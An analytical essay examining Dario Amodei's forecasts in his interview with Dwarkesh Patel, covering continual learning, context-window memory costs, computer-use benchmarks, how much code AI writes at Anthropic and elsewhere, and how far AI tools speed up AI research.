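General knowledge can reduce the number of examples a model needs, just as an editor with twenty years' experience learns a new client's taste faster than a beginner does, though it can't tell the model something that only Patel knows. Patel's ratings are consistent with this. In February 2026 he said that models did maybe "a seven-out-of-ten job" of choosing clips. Eight months earlier he had rated them five out of ten for such tasks, and they had improved without learning anything from him. He still hired people to choose clips, so the models weren't yet good enough for his purposes.

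For the rest, Amodei expects the AI to study Patel's earlier interviews, the reactions on Twitter, and the history of edits, and to question Patel and his staff. Video editing suits this approach because it leaves an unusually good record. Comparing the raw footage of an old episode with the published version can reveal hundreds of decisions about what to cut. But the record doesn't include the reasons for those decisions or any cuts that Patel rejected in conversation, so the AI would need to know what to ask him.

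### Whether code is a special case

Amodei's best evidence that models can do without on-the-job learning came from programming. He said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code. He also said that among complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, its lack of a year's experience at the company was "not high up on the list".

Patel replied that programming has an advantage most jobs lack, because the codebase serves as a written memory. Amodei answered that if a model can read the codebase and then do the work, it has learned, within minutes and inside its context window, what takes a new engineer six months.

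Both points are right, and they narrow the disagreement to how much of a job's knowledge is, or could be, written down. Even a codebase leaves some of it out. In his June essay, Patel complained that Claude Code would often undo an optimization that he and the model had worked out together. The program replaces a session with a summary when it grows too long, and the summary had left out why they made the change, which the code didn't record either.

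Companies can record meetings, save comments on drafts and ask employees to explain their corrections. A model could then read in an afternoon what a new employee hears over months. This works less well for knowledge that people can't put into words, such as why one pause in an interview is dramatic and another is dull. For that, the model needs many examples of good and bad pauses, which have to fit in its context window.

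### How much fits in a context window

Amodei described learning within the context window as like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". He estimated that a million tokens can hold days of human learning, which is about right. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words of English, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

Someone who read full-time for six months, or about 1,040 hours, would get through 15.6 million words, which is about 21 million tokens. Few jobs consist entirely of reading, so 10 million tokens is a reasonable guess for the text and speech an office worker takes in over that time. Patel suggested context windows of 10 million or 100 million tokens for six months of experience, and for text the lower figure looks sufficient.

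A video editor also has to watch footage. If a model uses 300 tokens for each second of video, the 142-minute interview with Amodei would take 2.6 million tokens, more than twice what fits in a million-token context window. Six months of watching footage full-time would take 1.1 billion.

Amodei's answer was to make the window longer, which he called "an engineering and inference problem" and not a research problem. The difficulty is memory. To avoid recalculating everything for each new token, a model stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token in every layer of the network. One is a key, which helps determine how relevant the earlier token is to later ones, and the other is a value, which holds the information that later tokens take from it. Engineers call this store the KV cache. Its size is

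bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number.

The 2 counts keys and values separately. Key-value heads are the parallel sets of keys and values in a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each list. Qwen3-235B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025 for anyone to download, has 94 layers, 4 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At two bytes per number, each token takes

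2 × 94 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 192,512 bytes.

| Material in the window | Tokens | Size of the KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| A full window of the size Amodei mentioned | 1 million | 193 gigabytes |
| The interview as video | 2.6 million | 492 gigabytes |
| An office worker's six months of text and speech | 10 million | 1.9 terabytes |
| Six months of reading full-time | 21 million | 4 terabytes |
| Six months of watching video full-time | 1.1 billion | 216 terabytes |

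Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. A million tokens would fill more than one chip and ten million would fill about 14, for a single user and before counting the model's weights. Reading the material also takes a lot of computation. A standard transformer compares every token with all the earlier ones, so a window ten times longer needs about a hundred times as many comparisons.

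Developers have already cut the memory each token needs. By the same formula, GPT-3, with 96 layers and 96 heads, needed 4.7 megabytes per token, about 25 times as much as Qwen3-235B. DeepSeek-V3, another downloadable Chinese model, stores a compressed version of the keys and values that takes about 70 kilobytes per token. This supports Amodei's optimism, although the savings came from redesigning part of the network, which many people would call research. Another 25-fold saving over Qwen3-235B would bring ten million tokens down to about 77 gigabytes, which fits on one chip, but six months of video would still need more than 60 chips.

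Customers already pay for long context. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $0.20 per million stored tokens that the model rereads. At that rate, an agent that took 100 steps with a full million-token window would cost $20 in rereading alone. With a full ten-million-token window, the same 100 steps would cost $200, for what might be an hour or two of human work.

### How well models use long inputs

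Patel's other worry was that models get worse as their input grows. Amodei said this can happen when a developer trains a model on short inputs and then lets customers use long ones. If he is right, training on longer inputs should fix the problem. Results from 2026 suggest that it can be fixed, at least for finding information in a long input.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test in which the model has to reproduce the answer to one particular request among eight very similar ones in a long conversation. Between 512,000 and a million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%. At half that length, Sol scored 91.5% and Astra made no mistakes, so Sol's score fell much more than Astra's as the conversation grew.

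An editor's job is harder than this test, which only requires looking up the right answer among eight. Learning someone's taste means drawing a general rule from thousands of past decisions, some inconsistent, and applying it to footage nobody has cut before.

Context windows didn't grow much in the months after the interview. In June 2026 the software developer Simon Willison wrote that Claude Fable 5 had a window of one million tokens, the length Amodei had mentioned in February.

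### Notes instead of longer windows

Much of the progress in 2026 came from letting models keep notes. OpenAI's Astra can carry notes from one context window to the next while it writes code, and can search earlier windows for details the notes left out. This addresses the problem Patel had with Claude Code, since the model can still find the reason for a change even if no summary mentions it. Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 play Slay the Spire, a card game that players usually lose many times before they win. Access to saved files helped it three times as much as it helped the older Opus 4.8, so newer models seem to be better at using their own notes.

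ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that players must work out without instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports that Nvidia raised Claude Opus 5's score from roughly 30% to 100% by adding memory and tools. The average human tester scored 48%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its private reasoning between moves, according to the software company MindStudio. Much of the models' apparent inability to learn was therefore due to a lack of memory.

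These results favor Amodei, because the models learned something new without any change to their weights. But in a game, the player finds out whether a move worked, often within seconds. Patel might tell an editor only that an episode felt slow, and the editor would have to work out which of several hundred cuts made it slow.

Redwood Research's Greenblatt identified the same weakness in a reply to Patel's June essay. He guessed that people learn at work mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what RL does. He thought AI could learn this way too, but that it was worse than people at judging its own work and needed more examples. He considered both gaps differences of degree, and thought they were shrinking. He also thought that simple fine-tuning (a short extra round of training on examples of Patel's choices) and a bit of RL would solve the podcast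 tasks, but that nobody had yet made this easy for customers to do.

Another reply, from someone who had worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, described how fine-tuning could turn into continual learning. A company would retrain its model on recent work every week, and eventually every day, until AI researchers found a more elegant method. The commenter saw a 50% chance of flexible learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. They expected AI that writes code better than people to speed up the research.

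Amodei told Patel there was "a good chance" of solving continual learning within a year or two, that is, by February 2028 at the latest. Patel had forecast more gradual progress in late 2025, when he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching the human level could take another 5 to 10 years. The note-taking systems fit the first part of that forecast fairly well, whatever the companies call them. Patel shortened his timelines in November 2026.

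Patel's objection defeats the short forecast only if the country of geniuses needs continual learning and nobody solves it in time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they need it and a 60% chance that someone solves it by early 2029. If the two are independent, the chance that a lack of continual learning blocks the forecast is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. They probably aren't, because if notes and long context windows are poor substitutes for learning, the problem is likely to be harder than Amodei thinks, and the chance of a solution by 2029 would be lower than 60%.

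### Barriers that dissolved

Amodei also suggested that continual learning might be another supposed barrier that disappears as models grow, as earlier ones tended to. Critics used to say, for example, that language models could handle grammar but not meaning, or that they found statistical patterns but couldn't reason. He admitted that some barriers are real, such as the need for data.

The record supports Amodei, but making models larger wasn't enough to get them to reason. Patel points out in his June essay that two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, which learned to reason through RL. The idea looks simple in hindsight, but it took a great deal of engineering and many failed attempts. If continual learning goes the same way, existing methods will eventually solve it, but a two-year delay would take up most of the time Amodei's forecast allows.

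Patel drew the opposite lesson from the same history. He said people weren't talking about continual learning a couple of years earlier, and noticed the gap only when models that seemed expert turned out to be less useful than expected. He argued that solving it might expose another missing ability. Amodei replied that there might not be another one, and pointed to software engineering as a job that models could soon do in full. The history can't settle their disagreement because it contains evidence for both views, in the problems already solved and the new ones discovered along the way.

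### Using a computer

Amodei also named a more ordinary obstacle, unreliable computer use, which he said was "actually blocking deployment". To edit Patel's videos, the AI has to operate editing software. He cited OSWorld, a benchmark in which a model carries out tasks on a real desktop. As he remembered it, scores had risen from about 15% in late 2024 to between 65% and 70%.

Scores kept rising. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August and the best agent system at 90.2%. People score 72.4% on the same 369 tasks, according to gentic.news. By that measure, models had passed the level of reliability Amodei was waiting for, but the typical task takes a person only about two minutes.

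In June the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators released *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a much harder version of OSWorld. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's policy, matching receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, and finding the employee's details in an old report. A new email changes the task halfway through, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user.

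The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks at about $72 each. Agents rarely had trouble with clicking or coding, but they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived while they worked, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check the result. They did worst when a task depended on information that nobody had stated. Lacking such information also makes a new employee less useful than an experienced one.

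Later scores are much higher, but most of the published ones give partial credit. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent that passes 26 of 27 equally weighted ones gets 96% for an expense claim that may still go to the wrong department. Steel, which collects results for the benchmark, lists both kinds of score for two of the newer agents:

| Agent | Partial credit | Tasks fully completed | Conditions |
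|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | Original version, June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | Tasks that work offline |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | $15.70 per task |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | Not listed | OSWorld 2.1, tasks that work offline |

The results can't be compared exactly because the conditions differed, but progress within half a year was clearly fast. The table also shows that partial credit is a poor guide to how many tasks a system completes. Fable 5.1 scored only five points more than Sai on partial credit but completed almost 50% more tasks.

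A forecast about computer use is also due this month. In 2025 Bricken and his Anthropic colleague Sholto Douglas told Patel that they expected reliable agents by the end of 2026. A user could say "Go do my taxes", and the agent would collect the receipts, chase the missing invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and file the form. Patel bet against it and gave even odds for 2028. Most people wouldn't trust a tax return to an agent that fully completes 41.7% of shorter tasks, though Fable 5.2 may do considerably better.

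Even the harder benchmark doesn't test what Patel cares about. Each task begins with a fresh workspace and ends within hours, so no agent works for the same person twice. The benchmark's designers also preferred results that a program can check, and a model's judgment of quality accounts for less than 12% of the total score. An agent could therefore score high without any sense of which moments in an interview are interesting.

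The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects that people have already completed for pay, is closer to an editor's work. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1. A freelancer usually works from a brief and the client's files, without six months to get to know the client, so a lack of on-the-job learning can't explain most of the failures. Greenblatt had likewise guessed in 2025 that something other than a lack of on-the-job learning was holding AI back on most useful tasks.

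## His forecast for software engineering

Software engineering is the earliest test of Amodei's larger forecast. AI has progressed faster there than in most jobs, and a computer can check much of the work, so his doubts about work that is harder to check, such as novels and missions to Mars, hardly apply. He forecasts "end-to-end coding" by February 2028, a year before the latest date in his hunch about the country of geniuses. He told Patel there was "no way" models wouldn't manage it within ten years.

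How much warning the test gives depends on what an engineer's job includes. Patel suggested that Amodei is "in some sense" a software engineer whose job includes writing long memos about his grand vision. Amodei answered that such memos are the company's work, not the engineer's, though engineers do write design documents. But he also counts technical direction as part of the "end-to-end" job, which is why Patel called that job AGI-complete.

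An engineer's technical direction is hard to separate from a company's vision. To decide whether to rebuild a payment system or patch it for another year, someone has to know what customers will want and how much the company can spend. If the job includes decisions like that, Patel is probably right, and full automation would come too late to serve as an early test. AI that left those decisions to people could arrive sooner, but it would be weaker evidence that a country of geniuses was close.

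### The ladder from lines of code to jobs

Amodei complained that people had "repeatedly misunderstood" his predictions about code. They heard "90% of the code" and thought he meant 90% of the engineers, when the two are "worlds apart". For Patel he laid out the stages in between, which form a ladder:

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of the lines of code | A model writes most of a new feature, and an engineer types the difficult parts |
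| AI writes 100% of the lines | The engineer types no code, but still sets up the computers and tests the feature |
| AI does 90% of today's engineering tasks | A model also sets up the computers, tests the feature and writes the memo about it |
| AI does 100% of today's engineering tasks | A model also sets the technical direction, such as which system to rebuild next |
| AI takes over the new tasks that engineers move on to | Engineers manage teams of models until a model can do the managing |
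| Demand for engineers falls by 90% | A company with 3,000 developers needs only 300 |

Amodei expects AI to move through every stage of automating software engineering, and he said it was doing so "very quickly". He also thinks that going from AI writing 90% of the code to writing all of it makes a big difference to productivity. He didn't explain why, but a likely reason is that an engineer who still has to write the last 10% must follow the rest closely, while one who writes none can give AI several tasks at once.

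### Why lines of code say little about output

When Amodei said that AI was "already almost there for software engineering", Patel asked by what metric, and brought up compilers, which translate the code people write into instructions a processor can run. In that sense compilers already write 100% of software, but that figure doesn't measure how much more productive they made programmers. Amodei said he agreed.

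The arithmetic supports Patel. If people write h lines and AI writes a share s of the total, then

total lines = h / (1 − s).

If AI writes 90% of a company's code, the total is ten times what its engineers write. The engineers could be writing as much as before while the company produces ten times as much code, or they could be writing a tenth as much while the company produces the same amount.

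More code isn't necessarily more useful work, either. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025), Greenblatt guessed that if AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, engineers' productivity would less than double, partly because AI lets people churn out code of very low value. One reader objected that good companies hold engineers responsible for the quality of the code they add, and expected at least a fourfold gain. But engineers can add good code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as a nicer page for viewing the results of an experiment.

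Writing code is also only part of the job. If it takes up a third of an engineer's week and AI cuts that time to zero, the engineer does 1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 times as much work.

### The March 2025 prediction

Amodei made his best-known software prediction at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months" and might be writing "essentially all" of it in twelve months. He added that programmers would still have to specify the overall design, make the code work with other people's and judge whether it was secure, but said AI would eventually take over these tasks too.

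In the same talk he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners would arrive within two to four years. His code prediction could be checked first, because he expected AI to be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025, and "essentially all" of it by March 2026.

He didn't say whose code he meant. Most listeners would have taken "the code" to mean all code, and in that sense he was badly wrong. When the six months were up, The Information asked Claude to score the prediction. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. These numbers came from industry surveys and are only as reliable as those surveys, but nobody produced an estimate anywhere near 90%. Rahul Sonwalkar, the founder of an AI startup, told the publication that 90% wouldn't surprise him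 for frontend code, which produces the part of a website or app that users see.

In October 2025 Amodei told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, and Amodei said it did "on many teams", though "not uniformly".

Greenblatt looked into that claim and didn't believe it. Drawing on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, he estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines the company added to its shared code. Only a minority of teams had reached 90%. If he also counted throwaway scripts, the share was probably closer to 90%, but he didn't think most people meant that by writing code. He concluded that the prediction had failed, and that Amodei's offhand figures don't deserve much trust when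 Amodei has a motive to make progress look fast. He was most worried by Amodei's refusal to admit the miss plainly.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes commentary on AI, also called the prediction "clearly wrong" after the Patel interview. He thought much of the error came from Amodei overestimating how quickly programmers would adopt the tools. But he also thought Amodei had come closer than people who expected little from AI coding.

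By February 2026 Amodei's defence had become more modest. He told Patel that the 90% prediction had come true "at least at some places", and that it was "a very weak criterion" anyway. He had a point about being misunderstood, since he had said from the start that programmers would still be needed. But "some places" is too easy a standard. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* cites the chief executive of the investment firm Y Combinator as saying that about a quarter of the startups it backed in winter 2025 had AI write at least 95% of their code. By that standard, the prediction was already true at about the time he made it.

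Greenblatt had asked Anthropic to publish an official number and say what it counted. Anthropic did so in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*. Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. According to a footnote, the higher figures from Anthropic's leaders included scripts and experimental code, the distinction Greenblatt had drawn eight months earlier. The 80% figure is conservative because the company can't trace every line Claude writes and other automatic tools produce some of the rest.

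Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in November that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. If the two figures count roughly the same thing, Anthropic passed 90% between 14 and 18 months after Amodei made his prediction of three to six months. Greenblatt had guessed 9 to 15 months. Amodei was right about the direction of change at Anthropic, but it took at least twice as long as he predicted.

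The second half of the prediction is harder to prove wrong because he said only that it "may" happen. It came true for some individuals in time. Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said in January 2026 that he hadn't written any code for more than two months. It probably hadn't come true for Anthropic as a whole, given the company's figure for May.

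### Who had reached 90% by late 2026

Other companies were behind Anthropic. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Sonar alongside that figure and notes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026) reports a later survey by the toolmaker JetBrains, which found that 90% of developers used coding agents every week.

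| Whose code | Date | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, merged lines | Before February 2025 | Low single digits |
| Anthropic, merged lines (Greenblatt's estimate) | October 2025 | About 50% |
| Anthropic, merged lines | May 2026 | More than 80% |
| Anthropic, code contributions | September 2026 | More than 90% |
| Google, new code | Fall 2025 | 50% |
| Google, new code | April 2026 | 75% |
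| Developers in Sonar's survey | 2025 | 42%, including code that AI only helped with |
| Developers in JetBrains' survey | 2026 | 47% |

Amodei's wording had become more careful by June 2026, when he wrote that AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies". The table supports this for Anthropic and Google, but among ordinary developers AI's share was still about half. Both surveys rely on people's guesses about their own work, so the small difference between their results doesn't mean much.

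Anthropic may already be past its 90% figure. According to Europa Press, its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as they averaged in 2024, when people still wrote nearly all of it. If they typed as much by hand as in 2024, they would be writing 1/45 of the code, or about 2%, and they surely type less now. AI and other automatic tools must therefore produce about 98% of the lines, which is nearly the second stage of the ladder.

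The same figures show why Patel distrusted lines of code. One quarter earlier, Anthropic had put the typical engineer's output at eight times the 2024 level, and had called even that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. An increase from 8 times to 45 times in three months can't mean that engineers did five times as much useful work. Part of the increase may come from a difference in method, since a few people running many agents can raise an average without changing what a typical engineer does.

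Patel had also asked why, if AI coding was so productive, he couldn't see a "renaissance of software". There is certainly more code. Developers made about a billion commits, or saved changes, on the code-hosting site GitHub in all of 2025. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic, they were making 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. In a separate analysis of Claude Code use, Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of a coding agent had more than doubled since late 2025. But Patel was asking about new features that people would notice, which commit counts don't measure.

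### Whole projects instead of lines

The third stage of the ladder requires AI to finish whole tasks, however many lines of code they take. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors (failures when one program sends a request to another) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated it would have taken a person four years.

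Work like this suits AI unusually well. Fixing other people's bugs is slow, and an engineer struggles to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind. The job also has a clear measure of success, the number of errors that remain.

Rewriting an old program in another programming language would suit AI for similar reasons. The old program would define nearly everything the new one should do, and engineers could run the two side by side to find mistakes. But people would already have decided on the technical direction, such as whether a rewrite was worthwhile.

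Greenblatt proposed a harder test in a November 2025 post for Redwood Research, where he worked out what AI would have to achieve first for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027. By June 2026, it would have to succeed more often than not at engineering tasks that take an employee two weeks. By about October or November, it would have to usually succeed at enormous projects that are easy to check, such as writing a new compiler for the programming language Rust from scratch that performs as well as the original. Claude's 800 fixes don't meet that standard because they were separate repairs rather than one large new program.

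### Most or all of an engineer's work by January 2027

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that models might be six to twelve months from doing most, or maybe all, of what software engineers do. The twelve months end in January 2027. Three weeks after Davos, he gave Patel a longer estimate of a year or two for the whole job. The two forecasts are compatible if models can do most of the job before they can do all of it, but anyone who scores the Davos forecast has to decide whether to test it against "most" or "all".

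Anthropic's own data make "most" plausible, at least at Anthropic. The company sorted its Claude Code sessions by difficulty and had another copy of Claude judge whether each one clearly succeeded without corrections. On the most open-ended problems, where even the engineer wasn't sure what the answer would look like, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In one such case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. This would normally have taken a person two or three days.

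A 76% success rate on hard problems means failure on about a quarter of them, and someone has to identify those failures. Engineers at Anthropic still chose the goals and reviewed the results, and the company reported in June that Claude remained far behind people in judging which goals to pursue. Review had become a bottleneck because Claude produced code faster than people could read it. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change as well. Based on the company's test on old code, these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website.

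"All" therefore looks out of reach by January, based on what is publicly known. Greenblatt's checkpoints put the automation of virtually all research engineering in December 2026, and in early November Anthropic was still telling investors that people led the development of its models. It also said it didn't expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, even if that became technically possible. This makes the later stages harder to score, because a company that keeps engineers in charge for safety will seem not to have reached them, even if its models could do the work alone.

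### Demand for engineers

In October 2025 Amodei said that if Claude writes 90% of the code, "you need just as many software engineers. You might need more," as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East quotes him. Four months later he told Patel that demand for engineers would eventually fall by 90%. Both can be true, because

engineers needed = software wanted / software produced per engineer.

If each engineer produces ten times as much and customers want ten times as much, the number of engineers stays the same. It falls by 90% only if output per engineer grows tenfold relative to demand. The surge in commits on GitHub suggests that people want much more code when it costs almost nothing.

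Amodei explained in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations why the fall in employment might come late and fast. As long as AI can't do some small part of the job, the person who does that part becomes more valuable, because a lot of other work depends on it. Once AI can do that part too, the company no longer needs the person. If he is right, steady employment among engineers in 2026 would be very weak evidence about their employment in 2028.

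## How much AI speeds up AI research

Engineers at AI companies build the next models, so Amodei's forecast for their work also affects his dates for the country of geniuses. A model that makes those engineers faster lets them finish its successor sooner, and the successor is more capable and helps them more. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop, notes that companies often use new models for this work before releasing them.

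*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into two links. Better AI helps researchers find more efficient training methods, and more efficient methods produce better AI from the same compute. The strength of the loop is the product of the two, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. The complete version, in which an AI system designs and develops its successor without people, is called recursive self-improvement.

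Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that one generation of AI may be only one to two years away from building the next on its own, which would be between January 2027 and January 2028. Less than three weeks later, he gave a much more modest estimate of what AI was already contributing.

### The 15–20% estimate

Amodei told Patel that coding models gave "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up". He said the speedup had been about 5% six months earlier, which he thought was too little to matter. He expected it to keep snowballing, through steps like "10%, 20%, 25%, 40%", and described the rise as "soft, smooth exponentials" that were relatively steep.

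"Total factor" is an economist's term for output relative to all the inputs combined, which here are people, chips and data. Amodei probably meant that Anthropic's model development as a whole went 15–20% faster, so that a year's progress took a little over ten months. He didn't say how he arrived at the number.

Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on the interview, didn't believe the speed-up was that small. He put his own speed-up from AI at more than 500%, and pointed out that a low estimate was against Amodei's interests. A company selling coding tools would indeed rather advertise a larger gain, but the low number also helped Amodei in the conversation, because Patel had just asked why AI coding hadn't given any company a lasting lead, and a small speed-up would explain that.

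Mowshowitz and Amodei could both be right, since one was describing his own work and the other a whole company's.

### Amdahl's law

Amodei mentioned Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up. Suppose a project takes one unit of time. AI helps with a share p of the work and makes that share s times faster. The rest still takes 1 − p, and the part with AI now takes p/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the overall speed-up:

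S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 30% of the work goes five times faster, the whole project goes 1 / (0.7 + 0.06) ≈ 1.32 times faster. If AI did that 30% instantly, the project would go only 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43 times faster.

Mowshowitz's 500% speedup means working six times as fast. If coding takes a fifth of the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes coding six times as fast, then the overall speedup is S = 1 / (0.8 + 0.2/6) = 1.2, or 20%, which is the top of Amodei's range.

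| Share of the work AI helps with | Speed-up if AI is five times faster | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.78 | 5 |
| 90% | 3.57 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.81 | 100 |

In the last column, halving the share of work left to people doubles the speed. Raising the automated share from 30% to 50% increases the speed by less than half, while raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies the speed by ten. Automating tasks steadily can therefore produce the smooth but steep rise that Amodei described.

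It also means that the remaining human steps limit how fast the research goes. Once AI does 90% of the work instantly, all of the project's time goes into the other 10%, and a faster model doesn't help. To speed up further, the company has to hand over another step to AI, as Anthropic found when code review became its bottleneck. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly predicts that the company's own researchers will spend more and more of their time on whatever is hardest to automate.

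Some slow steps don't involve people. A training run takes weeks no matter who starts it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that researchers wait a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model.

The formula compares how long the same project takes with and without AI, so it leaves out work that nobody would have done without AI.

### From faster engineers to faster progress

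Greenblatt estimated in his Redwood Research post that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. Engineering is only one kind of labor in AI research, and researchers need chips for their experiments. Developers also improve models by training them with more compute and data, and faster engineers don't speed up chip production.

Some rough numbers show how this works. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, meaning that a given result takes a third as much compute a year later. By Amodei's figure, compute grows at about the same rate, so better methods and more compute each account for half of the progress. Let m be how many times faster researchers improve their methods. Then

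pace of progress = 0.5 + 0.5m.

A pace of 1.7 requires m to be 2.4. On these assumptions, Greenblatt's estimate implies that engineers who work ten times faster improve methods only 2.4 times faster.

A similar gap appeared at Anthropic in 2025. Greenblatt cited results in which employees thought Claude made them 20–40% faster. Amodei later estimated the total speed-up in roughly the same period at 5%. Greenblatt concluded that AI could transform engineering well before it greatly changed the rate of progress, and this was one of his reasons for doubting Anthropic's early dates.

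### Developers who felt faster

Patel wondered whether the gains were real. He brought up a trial in which developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR experiment with 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. When they could, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

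Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning specialists 38%.

Patel remembered the trial as finding a 20% drop in output, measured by how much code the projects accepted. The trial actually measured time and found that work took 19% longer. That means about 16% less work per hour, so he slightly overstated the drop.

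Amodei replied that the gains within Anthropic were "really unambiguous". He said the company was under too much commercial pressure to have time for feeling productive without being productive. He added that it worried about competitors using its tools, which would make no sense if the tools slowed people down, and that he could see the results in new models every few months.

Commercial pressure doesn't make people better at judging their own speed. The developers in METR's study were experienced professionals earning $150 an hour, and they still misjudged their speed after finishing the work. Patel made this point, though he granted that Anthropic was obviously progressing fast. The new models are better evidence of a speedup than people's own estimates, but much of their improvement came from more compute.

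Amodei could have given a stronger answer by citing his own estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic by only about 5% in the summer of 2025. The trial ran from February to June that year, and a speedup that small is compatible with a slowdown among the trial's developers, who had spent years on the same projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues also warned against applying the result to other settings or later models.

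Eleven days after the interview came out, METR (2026) published the results of a follow-up with newer tools, in which 57 developers completed more than 800 tasks. The ten who had been in the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both estimates were very uncertain. For the returning developers, the true effect could plausibly have been anything from 38% less time to 9% more.

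METR considered even these results unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore missed much of the work where AI helps most, and METR thought the real speed-up was probably larger. The pay was also lower, at $50 an hour, which may have put off other developers.

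The follow-up makes Patel's objection much weaker but doesn't confirm Amodei's estimate of 15–20%. An 18% saving in time makes a developer about 22% faster, which is close to that estimate, but the saving applies to individual programming tasks, while Amodei's estimate was for everything that goes into a model.

### Leaders who keep changing places

Patel also objected that if the best coding model helps its owner build the next one, the leader should pull further ahead with each model. Instead, he said, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were just "shifting around the podium every few months".

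Amodei answered that the advantage had been too small to notice six months earlier and was now gradually growing. He added that some competitors were using Anthropic's models internally, and that Anthropic was not perfect at preventing this.

Amodei's answer works for the period Patel was asking about. Suppose AI makes one company 20% faster and its rival 15% faster. After a year, the first has done 14.4 months of work at the old pace and the second 13.8, a lead of less than three weeks. One failed training run could set the first company back by more than that. But leaders would also change places if AI contributed nothing, so the lack of a lasting lead doesn't support Amodei either.

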